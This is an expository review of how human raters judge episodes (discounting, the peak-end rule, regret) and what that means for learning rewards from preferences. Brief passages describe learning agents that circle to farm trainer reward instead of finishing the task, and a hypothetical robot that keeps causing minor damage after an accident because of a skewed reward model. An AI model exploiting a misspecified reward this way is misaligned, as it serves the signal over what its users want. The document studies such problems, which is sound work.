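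Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show how a perfectly patient person could come to look hyperbolic. Suppose the person has to guess how good a future reward will be, and the variance of the error in the guess grows in proportion to the delay. A sensible person trusts a noisy guess less and stays closer to the average for rewards of that kind. If that average is zero, the expected value of a reward worth u is, on average,

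u / (1 + αt)

where t is the delay and α is the error variance added per period, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. If each day of delay adds a fifth of that variance, α is 0.2 and the curve is exactly the one in the table. This person's choices also reverse, because guesses improve as a reward gets closer. But they see no reason to tie their own hands, so the model cannot explain why people at Berkeley wanted their earlier plan to bind. Then again, those people wanted it only when it was free.

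A system that learns from people should follow their discount curve if it reflects a preference but not if it reflects a mistake, and the evidence on which of these people think it is is mixed. Frederick and colleagues report that people who depart from the discounted-utility model generally do not think they have made an error, even after someone explains the pattern to them. But Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

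### Learners that discount hyperbolically

Uncertainty about risk can also produce hyperbolic discounting, and reinforcement learning researchers have built agents on this idea. A constant discount is the right response to a known, constant risk that a reward will vanish. If a promised reward has a 90% chance of remaining available each day, its weight should shrink by 10% a day. Now suppose a person thinks the daily chance is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. The average weight after one day is 0.7, a loss of 30%. Between the tenth day and the eleventh, the loss is only about 10%, because a reward that has lasted ten days almost certainly has the 90% chance. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight after time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). Averaging the constant discounts of several people also makes the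 discount rate fall over time.

Fedus and colleagues turn this average into an algorithm. A neural network estimates the value of each action under many constant discount factors at once, and a weighted average of the estimates approximates the value under a hyperbolic discount. The network learns each estimate through Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions. They tested the method in a small environment where longer paths lead to larger rewards at an uncertain risk, and then on Atari games. Learning under many discount factors often improved on Rainbow, a strong Atari agent, though they describe this gain as independent of hyperbolic discounting.

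Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that this agent's policy does not change over time, so it cannot show reversals. They make the value of a state also depend on the time elapsed, and train a neural network to satisfy the equation that the best values must obey. They also estimate a discount curve from decisions, though they tested this method only on two simulated problems. One of their theorems shows why the constant discount is convenient. Under the plain hyperbola, the total value of a steady, endless reward of 1 is 1 + 1/1.2 + 1/1.4 + …, which grows without limit, so their method needs a curve that falls faster.

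Unlike a tempted person, this agent keeps to its plan, because in their equations it updates its estimate of the risk as it survives. In the example with k = 0.2, after 30 safe days the agent gives one more day of waiting a weight of 7/7.2, so it values 110 tomorrow at 106.9 and waits. A person who restarts the discount curve each day values the 110 at 91.7 and takes the 100. Both would have given the same answers on the first day, so no set of choices made in one sitting could distinguish them.

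Researchers have also varied the discount factor, γ, in learning from human reward, but there too it was the learning agent's discount factor. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone (2012) had people train agents to reach a goal by rewarding or punishing them. Agents with γ near 1 did badly. People gave more reward than punishment, so these agents could earn more by circling and collecting reward than by reaching the goal, which ended the episode. Agents with γ near 0, which gave little weight to anything beyond the next reward, did better. In a follow-up published in 2013, Knox and Stone let the task continue after the agent reached the goal, and agents with γ near 1 then learned well. Engineers can use these results to choose γ for training, but the results do not measure how the trainers themselves weighed sooner against later rewards.

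### From payments to video clips

If raters discounted rewards at the rates people apply to money, it would make almost no difference to their judgements. Even at k = 0.2 per day, a reward at the end of a five-minute clip keeps 99.9% of its weight. But discount rates can differ between tasks. Gabaix and Laibson describe monkeys that appeared to discount by 10% per second in an abstract on-screen task, but hardly discounted in an on-screen foraging task with the same timing. Augenblick and colleagues cite experiments in which people also made inconsistent choices over short periods, when the rewards were squirts of juice and soda. Raters might therefore discount within a few minutes, though the experiments with people tested this only with drinks.

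A rater chooses after watching both clips and never receives the rewards in them. The rater therefore faces no risk that a goal already scored on screen won't happen, and doesn't need to guess how good it will be. Memory could still add noise, but it would probably blur the start of the clip more than the end, which is the opposite of ordinary discounting. The economist Arthur Pigou, whom Gabaix and Laibson quote, thought in 1920 that past pleasures shrink with distance just as future ones do, so a viewer who fits his description would give the last seconds the most weight.

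Difficulty is the explanation most likely to apply to raters, because they also have to combine many separate moments into one answer. If this difficulty makes people underreact to the length of a delay, it might also make raters underreact to the length of a good or bad stretch. The summed-reward model would then be wrong even for a rater with no time preference. This is a guess by analogy, since Enke and colleagues tested choices about payments, not clips.

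Studies of choices between whole sequences are closer to the rater's task than studies of choices between two payments. Frederick and colleagues describe one in which people planned five Saturday dinners. When the only special meal was at a French restaurant, 89% preferred it on the third weekend to the first. When both plans also ended with a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 51% preferred the French meal on the third. Adding the same lobster dinner to both plans cannot change the difference between their total values, so these people were not adding up a fixed value for each dinner. They seem to have wanted the special meals spread out.

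People also tend to like sequences that improve. In another study in the review, Gretchen Chapman asked people about headaches lasting from an hour to twenty years, in which the same total pain either eased or worsened. Between 82% and 92% preferred the pain that eased. A discount factor below 1 gives the most weight to the start of a headache, so it predicts the opposite choice. However, these people were imagining their own futures, which raters don't do when they compare clips.

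## Judging painful episodes and a virtual dog

A rater who compares two clips is judging behaviour that is already over. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have compared people's retrospective judgements of episodes, mostly painful ones, with records of how each moment felt. The judgements depend heavily on a few moments and hardly at all on how long the episode lasted, so they are not sums of those momentary feelings. The participants were not rating robots, however, and some of the findings apply better than others to people who do.

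### Ninety seconds in cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the students held their other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied which trial came first. The students reported their discomfort throughout by turning a dial that ran from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. It fell by about 2.7 points during the last 30 seconds of the long trial.

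The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so nobody who wanted to minimise pain should have chosen it, but 22 of the 32 did. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose the long trial and 6 the short one. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial, so the effect did not come from asking people to report their pain during the trials.

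About half of the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but their choices correlated only weakly (0.16) with their comparison of the two durations. Their choices correlated much more strongly (0.80) with their comparison of overall discomfort, and that comparison was usually wrong. On average, the students remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall and as less cold at its worst.

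### The peak-end rule

Kahneman and colleagues explain these choices with what psychologists now call the peak-end rule. It predicts the verdict on an episode from two of its moments:

verdict = w × (most intense moment) + (1 − w) × (final moment)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the episode's length. Psychologists use the term "duration neglect" for people's disregard of length.

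An earlier experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman tested the rule on written records. People read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by someone else every five minutes during an ordeal such as loud drilling, and judged how bad each ordeal was. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8, although the longer series was the same ordeal with five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and the end, equally weighted, accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgments. Adding duration raised this by only 3 percentage points.

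The table treats these ratings as negative rewards and adds a second pair of episodes.

| Rewards | Sum | Average | Peak-end verdict (w = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −5, −8 | −15 | −5 | −8 |
| −2, −5, −8, −4 | −19 | −4.75 | −6 |
| −1, −1, −6, −1 | −9 | −2.25 | −3.5 |
| −3, −3, −3, −3 | −12 | −3 | −3 |

The extra step of −4 lowers the sum by 4 but raises the peak-end score by 2. With the usual logistic curve, the summed-reward model gives the longer ordeal a 2% chance of being preferred to the shorter one, while a peak-end rater would prefer it 88% of the time. A sum of negative rewards cannot reproduce this preference, because adding another negative number always lowers the total. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call the requirement that added pain make an episode worse temporal monotonicity, and they give it the force of a logical principle. They describe summing over time as an appealingly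 simple model that obeys it.

A fitted reward could reproduce the preference for the longer ordeal by giving its last step, the −4, a reward of +2, which treats moderate pain as good. But if the −4 follows a single −2, the peak-end verdict falls from −2 to −4, so the same step needs a reward of −2. Adding a memory to the state removes this conflict, as it does for the rater who judges by the worst moment. The four steps of the longer ordeal can then earn −2, −3, −3 and +2, which add up to the verdict of −6. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) uses the same device for a simulated chooser that remembers only the best result each option has ever given.

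A rater who averages the moments would also prefer the longer ordeal in the first pair. When all clips have the same length, the average and the sum rank them in the same order, so averaging does no harm. Duration neglect is therefore a minor problem for fixed-length clips like those used in 2017, but a serious one when people compare whole drives or conversations of different lengths. Peak-end judgement can cause problems even when lengths are equal. In the second pair, the episode with one very bad step is better by both sum and average, but the peak-end rater prefers the one that is moderately bad throughout.

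### Adding time to a colonoscopy

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the idea on 682 hospital outpatients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but much milder than the rest of the colonoscopy. Staff learned each patient's assignment from an envelope they opened only at the final stage, so the assignment could not influence what they did earlier. Patients rated their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10.

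In the last three minutes, pain averaged 1.7 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other. Afterwards the extended group rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They also ranked the procedure as slightly less unpleasant, relative to experiences such as a visit to the dentist, than the other group did. The effect on behaviour was less clear. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for the patient's history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 96%.

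Data from the same trial suggest that peak and end pain don't fully explain how patients remembered the procedure. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain over the whole procedure, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with pain at the end and only 0.10 with duration. The peak and the end may predict memory better together, as the rule combines them, than either does alone, but average pain clearly mattered too. A patient who averages would also remember the extended procedure as milder, since the added minutes hurt less than the others. But average pain differed by only 0.2 points between the groups, which is probably too little to explain the whole difference in memory.

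Many other studies have found similar results. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and people's overall verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.66. That correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The peak-end score predicted verdicts better than the first moment, the mildest moment or the trend did, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average predicted them about as well as the peak-end score. This weakens the case for replacing the sum with the peak-end rule, because a rater who averages is consistent with the standard model when the clips are of equal length.

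The special weight on endings is also disputed. Tully and Meyvis argued in 2016 that people do not inherently overweight them. Kahneman and colleagues expect exceptions to their own rule. Duration may matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than expected, the opening may sometimes dominate, and hopeful moments may count for nothing if the episode ends in disappointment.

The rule is also harder to apply to a recording in which many things happen. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) use it in *PREFAB* to choose which parts of a gameplay recording players should label with their own emotions. They note that peaks and ends are difficult to define when events overlap, so they treat each abrupt change in emotional intensity as the peak of a new event and the end of the previous one. Someone who divided the same recording into different events could get a different result from the same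 formula.

### Sequences that people plan in advance

Memory can't explain every departure from adding, because people also depart from it when they plan sequences that haven't happened yet. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, tested a formula more general than a constant discount. It gives each period any weight at all and adds up the weighted values:

V = w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + …

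They asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Of the 86% who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. That choice requires the first month to have more weight. But when they chose between French then Greek and Greek then French, 57% put the French dinner second, which requires the second month to have more weight. The pattern was the same when an ordinary dinner at home replaced the Greek one. Most people eat at home anyway, so this question differed from the one about the French dinner alone only by reminding the students that they were choosing a sequence.

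In another example, 48 museum visitors scheduled one weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% chose to see the aunt first. When the weekends were 26 weeks apart, only 52% did. Loewenstein and Prelec interpret this as a reversal that ordinary time preference can't explain. That overstates the result for the group, since a bare majority still chose to see the aunt first. But at least 18 of the 48 must have switched, and no constant discount factor fits their choices, because putting the friends second requires a factor above 1 and putting them first requires one below 1.

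Some of their explanations for the taste for improvement fit raters better than others. One is that people enjoy looking forward to good things and want to get bad things over with, but a rater has nothing to look forward to in a clip of a robot. Another is that people adapt to the current level and notice falls more than equal rises, which could easily affect someone watching a performance improve or decline. Recency could also affect them, since the last thing a viewer sees is likely to be the most salient when they choose. Both effects would lead a rater to favour a clip that starts badly and ends well over one with the same moments in the opposite order, although an undiscounted sum values the two clips equally.

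Loewenstein and Prelec also found that people like good outcomes spread evenly over time, as in the earlier example of the French and lobster dinners. A Markov reward could express this preference only if the state recorded when the other good dinners take place.

### Feedback for a virtual dog

In all these studies, people judged an episode as a whole. When people judge single actions, their verdict can depend on what the learner did before the episode began. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, hired people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock (scored −50) to praise and treats (scored 50).

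Before the training, the researchers told each person that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared people's feedback on the first step of that round, when every dog made the same move in the same place.

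| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Only the feedback for the bad dog differed reliably from the rest, and the gap between the alright dog and the good one may be due to chance. Feedback varied a lot between trainers, with standard deviations between 20 and 25 points in each group.

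A reward that depends only on the dog's position and its step has to be the same in all three cases. The regret model fails here as well, since the detour falls equally far short of the best route whichever dog takes it. MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage function instead:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected return if the learner takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V is the expected return if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose each route is a single action, and the route across green is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 9. The advantage of the detour, Q − V, is then +3 for a dog that usually crosses the green, 0 for one that usually takes the detour and −4 for one that usually takes the best route.

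This predicts the correct sign of the feedback for the bad dog and the good dog, but not for the alright dog, which repeated its usual behaviour and got the lowest average feedback of all. Its trainers may have been comparing its behaviour with the best route as well as with its past behaviour. The instructions asked for the fastest permitted route, and the dog had now failed to find it three times.

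MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind is good teaching. A trainer can reward a halfway step until the learner has mastered it, then demand more, and can stop praising once praise is no longer needed. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly rather than treating it as a reward to maximise. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. TAMER, an older method from Knox and Stone, assumes that the feedback for an action is fixed, and in one case this made the robot forget what it had learned when the trainer's praise tapered off.

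The advantage function does not model all human feedback either. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the kind of feedback people give can depend on the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer receives. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for, and found that it can behave sub-optimally under each. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

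Comparisons partly protect against this effect. A rater who holds a clumsy robot to a low standard probably applies the same standard to both clips, and anything added equally to both sums drops out of the choice formula. The protection is weaker if the clips come from different stages of training and the rater can tell which is which. It is also weaker if the clips start from very different situations, because a rater who looks for improvement will then subtract a different baseline from each.

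### Two short clips side by side

Raters usually see two clips at the same time, each a second or two long, which is very different from recalling a medical procedure. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, designed their experiments with the peak-end rule in mind. They reasoned that raters may give too much weight to a video's later parts, which are easier to remember, and to its most intense moments. If the clips play one after the other, their order may matter too, for example because the first sets the standard for the second. They therefore showed short videos side by side, looped them and set no time limit, hoping to "partially mitigate" the peak-end effect.

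Looping should help with memory. A rater who has missed or forgotten the start can watch it again, and once a video has repeated several times its end hardly stands out. But Kahneman and colleagues attribute duration neglect in the cold-water experiment mainly to attention rather than memory, because most students could recall which trial was longer and didn't use the information. The people who read lists of discomfort ratings had only three or four numbers to remember in the example, and the peak and end still dominated their verdicts. Looping a video doesn't stop a rater from judging it by its worst moment.

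Raters are watching someone or something else, so the most relevant evidence is about observers. In an earlier colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, the doctor and nurse also judged how much each patient had suffered, without seeing the patient's own ratings. Their judgments also depended mostly on the worst and final moments, and were unrelated to the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. Observers can evidently show this pattern without feeling the pain themselves. However, the doctor and nurse saw each procedure only once and were working during it.

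Bewley and Lecue did not compare looped videos with videos shown once, so we can't tell from their experiments how much looping helped. They trained systems on the combined labels of 62 people in four simulated tasks. The results were good in two tasks and poor in the other two, where they suspect that the reward model failed to distinguish the goal from behaviour that usually accompanied it. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment has to show the same events in different orders and vary whether raters can replay the clip.

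The peak-end rule matters less for clips of a second or two than for several minutes of behaviour that a rater watches only once. Bewley and Lecue still use an unweighted sum, and acknowledge that its advantage is mathematical convenience rather than psychological evidence.

### Error or preference

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner knocks over a vase and then bumps gently into several chair legs before it stops. A peak-end rater will judge this clip more kindly than one that ends with the vase. A reward model that tracks the worst moment could predict such ratings perfectly, but a robot trained on it could learn to keep going after a serious accident, causing further minor damage, when it ought to stop. The owner presumably doesn't want the extra bumps, so modelling the rater more accurately would make the robot's behaviour worse in this case.

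Kahneman and colleagues use a similar argument to call their students' choice a mistake. They doubt that any student, offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, would have preferred to keep a hand in the slowly warming water. The students also gave no reason that would justify the extra pain, and one muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". Simulations by Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, suggest how such a mistake could arise. They trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two paths. The first gave a reward of 2 at each of ten steps, and the second gave only two rewards, of 10 and 6. The first path was worth more, but under some training settings the network estimated a higher value for the second, because large rewards caused very large updates. A training method that scales down such updates removed the error. This shows that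 a learning process can produce a bias towards peaks, but not that human memory works this way.

The colonoscopy patients are a harder case. Kahneman and colleagues observe that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain whose only benefit is a better memory, but that most patients who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. People usually trust a choice based on experience more than one based on a description. The researchers leave open which preference should count.

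The taste for well-spread dinners looks much more like a real preference. The students who planned them could see the whole sequence, had no false memories of it, and could expect to enjoy the wait. A meal-planning assistant that scored each dinner separately would serve them badly, and correcting their answers to fit a sum of separate scores would discard something they wanted. A rater may also have a good reason to give extra weight to the end of a clip. If a robot fumbles at first and then works smoothly, the end is better evidence of what it will do next.

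Feedback to the virtual dog is different again, because the trainer who praises a detour doesn't want detours. The praise is useful guidance about which way the dog should change, so it shouldn't be discarded as a mistake, but treating it as a reward would teach the dog to prefer the detour.

If raters are making mistakes, engineers can shorten the clips, allow replays or show a running count of collisions beside the video. If the pattern is a preference, they can add memory to the state or let the reward model learn how much each moment counts. Engineers often can't tell mistakes from preferences by looking at the choices alone, but they can show raters the collision counts for both clips and ask again. Raters who then change their verdict were probably making a mistake, while those who keep it may care about something that the count leaves out.

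## Judging a delivery van's route

The peak-end rule describes how people combine the moments inside an episode. A rater may also care about what lies outside it, such as the trouble a robot is heading for when the clip stops. Knox and colleagues tested this in 2022 by teaching people the rewards in a simple driving game and then asking them to compare short routes. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could compare the summed-reward model's prediction for each pair of routes with what people chose.

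### How regret works

Regret measures how much a segment loses compared with the best possible behaviour. To calculate it we need the value of a state, V*(s), which is the highest return that anyone could earn from s onwards. When every action has a certain result, the regret of one step is

regret of a step = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

where r is the step's reward and s′ is the state it leads to. The best action has a regret of 0, and any other action has a positive regret.

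Suppose a van pays 1 for each move, gets no bonus for arriving, and is five moves from its destination. The best return from here is −5. A move directly away costs 1 and leaves the van six moves from its destination, so its regret is −5 − (−1 − 6) = 2. The van has wasted one move and needs another to undo it. A second move away also has a regret of 2, which makes 4 in total. The value of the state in between cancels out when we add the two steps, so for a whole segment

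regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

Two moves towards the destination also cost 2, but their regret is 0. The summed-reward model therefore predicts an even split between the two routes. The regret model keeps the logistic curve and replaces the summed rewards with regret:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

This gives the van that makes progress a 98% chance of being preferred.

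Knox and colleagues also illustrate the difference with two cars near a brick wall. One car drives from safety towards the wall, and the segment stops just before the crash. The other starts on course for a crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −20, a scrape −2 and everything else 0, and the first car can no longer avoid the wall when its segment ends. The summed rewards are 0 for the first car and −2 for the second, so the summed-reward model gives the first car an 88% chance of being preferred. However, the best return available to the first car has dropped from 0 to −20, so its regret is 20. The second car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is 0, and the regret model predicts that almost everyone will prefer it.

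When actions have uncertain results, the formula compares decisions instead of outcomes:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q* is the expected return from taking action a and then behaving as well as possible. The difference Q* − V* is the optimal advantage, which compares an action with the best behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used a similar advantage to explain the feedback given to the virtual dog, but theirs compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour.

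Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a one in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000, so buying it loses 1 on average. A segment in which someone buys the ticket and wins has a summed reward of 998, but its regret is 1, the same as if the ticket had lost. The regret model therefore assumes that people prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge segments by either reward or regret, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use.

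### 1,812 choices about a van

In the experiment, a van moved around a 10-by-10 grid. It gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A roadblock deducted 1 more point, and a coin added 1, which at best cancelled the penalty for the move.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They described the rewards as dollars, said the goal was to make as much money as possible with the van, and let people drive it on practice maps. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of routes, most of them three moves long. Of the 143 participants, they excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50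 made 1,812 choices.

The table gives each model's average loss on choices that the researchers held back from fitting. The last column converts that loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the choice people made.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Start, sum and end, each with its own weight | 0.55 | 58% |

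Regret predicts the choices modestly better than summed reward, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Allowing for a fixed chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, did not change any of the losses.

Stronger evidence comes from pairs of routes with the same difference in summed reward. Among these, people still tended to choose the route that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The summed-reward model cannot explain this because it has no term for the van's position.

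The model in the last row of the table fits a separate weight to each part of regret. Relative to a weight of 1 on the summed reward, the value of the final state gets 0.94 and the value of the starting state gets −0.53, whereas the regret model requires 1 and −1. People therefore gave nearly full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half to where it started. This may also explain why the raters in Luan and colleagues' study preferred later clips of an expert opening a window, since raters who give the starting position only half its full weight will favour clips that begin closer to success.

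The experiment's conditions probably helped the regret model. Participants had learned the rewards and practised driving, so they could see where a route was heading, and the instruction to make as much money as possible encourages people to think about what comes next. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, raters were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. The researchers also deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, and randomly chosen pairs might show less difference between the models. But they made the best route hard to find from most squares, which put the regret model at a disadvantage because it assumes people can recognise the best behaviour.

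### Rewards learned from few choices and many

Knox and colleagues tested whether the preference model affects the learned reward. They divided the choices at random into equal parts and fitted a reward to each part under both models. They then computed the best policy for each fitted reward and scored it on the true rewards, where 0 is the score for driving at random and 1 is the best possible score.

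With 181 or more choices, both models always led to scores above 0.9, which the researchers count as near-optimal. With 18 to 91 choices, the regret model reached this level more often, although at 18 choices the difference in scores could be due to chance. The researchers also tested the fitted rewards on 100 new maps. When fitted to 91 or 362 choices, the summed-reward model fell short of near-optimal driving about twice as often as the regret model. At four other sample sizes, the two did about equally well.

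These results include a second round of comparisons that the researchers added solely to help the summed-reward model. With only the 1,437 choices from the first round, the regret model scored 0.999 and the summed-reward model scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random.

That failure comes from how the routes were paired and has little to do with how people judge them. In the first round, both routes in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so a constant added to every move's reward cancelled out and could not be inferred from the choices. If the fitted rewards happen to make moves profitable, the van never delivers anything and, under the true rewards, loses money indefinitely.

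The second round included pairs in which one route ended early. If a route ends after one move and the program counts the two missing moves as worth 0, adding a constant c to every real move raises the full route's sum by 3c but the short route's by only c, so the choice between them gives information about c. Removing just these pairs from the full data brought the score back down to −12.7. The same kind of problem occurred with simulated raters who followed the summed-reward model exactly, when their data lacked early endings, so the low score is not evidence about whether people add up rewards.

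One weakness of the repair, as Knox and colleagues point out, is that it assumes raters value the time after an episode at exactly 0. A rater may instead think that a van that finishes early can do something else useful.

Simulations also show how much each model could learn from a rater who followed it perfectly. On 100 random maps, 30 choices led to near-optimal driving on 83 maps under the regret model and 73 under the summed-reward model. With 3,000 choices, the figures were 96 and 91. Choices based on regret seem to carry more information, at least when segments are three steps long. With 20-step segments and raters who made no errors, the two models did about equally well.

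### What unlimited choices could reveal

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited choices would determine it well enough to recover the best policies. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds for raters who choose by regret. These raters rank segments made up entirely of best actions highest, because such segments have zero regret and all others have more. A reward function that fits unlimited choices perfectly must reproduce this ranking. The top segments together contain every best action in every state, so the reward function must also give the right best policies. The proof requires comparisons of all possible segments, which no real dataset contains.

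The regret model also responds correctly when we add a constant to the reward for each move. If each move has a reward of 1 instead of −1, driving in circles becomes the best behaviour, and the routes that make deliveries have positive regret. The rater's choices would change, so the data can rule out the wrong constant.

The constant is one of three problems with raters who choose by summed reward. A second arises when raters make no errors. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is best if the prize is 11, and the safe one is best if the prize is 9. In both cases, a rater who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so the answers show the order of the outcomes but not their sizes.

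Errors help because raters make them more often when the rewards are closer together. Under the logistic formula, a rater would mistakenly choose the safe outcome over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100. In principle, this difference is enough to tell whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but nobody is likely to collect that many answers about one pair. Using error rates this way also makes the learned reward depend on people making errors at exactly the rates in the formula.

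A rater who chooses by regret judges the decision to gamble rather than its outcome, so they rank winning and losing segments equally and prefer both to the safe one if the prize is above 10. In one set of simulations, entering certain squares gave the van an even chance of winning 1,000 or losing 50. The regret model led to near-optimal driving on all ten maps, but the summed-reward model did so on none, even though the raters simulated for it could make errors. The rewards were probably so large that errors almost never occurred.

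### One-step segments and the discount

The remaining problem is that choices between one-step segments can't determine the discount factor γ, although the best policy often depends on it. The summed-reward formula never discounts a segment's first reward, so any value of γ fits these choices equally well. This matters for chatbots because their raters usually compare single answers, which the formula treats as one-step segments.

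Choices based on regret depend on γ even for single steps. Suppose one action earns 0 now and leads to a reward of 3 two steps later, while another earns 2 now and nothing afterwards. A rater sees only the first step of each. Under the summed-reward model, the rater compares 0 with 2 whatever the discount. Under the regret model, the rater also considers where each step leads, and so compares 3γ² with 2. The probability of choosing the first action is 0.73 with γ = 1 and 0.48 with γ = 0.8. The proof for regret therefore still works when γ is unknown, although it guarantees only that the fitted reward and discount together give the correct optimal policies, not that the fitted γ matches the rater's.

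Knox and colleagues discuss discounting further in an appendix, where they give both models a version with a constant γ. For a segment of n steps with certain results, regret becomes

regret = V*(start) − [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV*(end)]

They are sceptical of building a γ below 1 into the fit, except perhaps for people trained to discount exponentially, as in some financial work. They think the kind of hyperbolic approximation that Fedus and colleagues built is promising for segment comparisons, but they did not try it. They fitted the van data without a discount, and used a γ of 0.999 when computing policies only to keep the totals finite for a van that never stops.

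The van data could not have settled the question, because discounting has little effect over a route of three moves and the researchers had taught people to value a dollar earned later the same as a dollar earned now.

### What regret leaves in place

Regret is an alternative to the summed-reward model, but it is still built on a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action (or transition). V* and Q* are derived from this reward. Each step's regret also depends only on the state and action, and a segment's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps. Any discount is constant.

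The regret model drops only one of the summed-reward model's four claims, that people judge solely what happens inside the segment. A viewer who marks down a whole drive because of an early collision doesn't fit the regret model either, unless the state records the collision. The same goes for a rater who judges by the peak and the end, or whose discounting is hyperbolic. The regret model's better fit to the van data is therefore evidence that people look beyond the segment, but not evidence about whether their rewards depend on history.

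Fitting the regret model is also harder. Every candidate reward has its own best policy, so in principle the program must solve the task again each time it adjusts the reward. For the van, Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing 70 policies in advance and estimating V* and Q* from them. This was practical because the reward was a weighted sum of only six features. They acknowledge that choosing suitable policies may be difficult in complex tasks.

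### Mistaking advantage for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for how systems trained with the summed-reward model could succeed even if people judge by regret. The usual software fits a function of state and action whose sums over segments predict the rater's choices. If the rater chooses by regret, that function is the optimal advantage. The engineers then train a system on it as though it were a reward.

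If the fit is perfect, this mistake does not harm the final policy. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest possible return is therefore 0, which the system gets by always taking the best action. The discount factor also no longer matters, because the best future return is 0 whatever the system does now.

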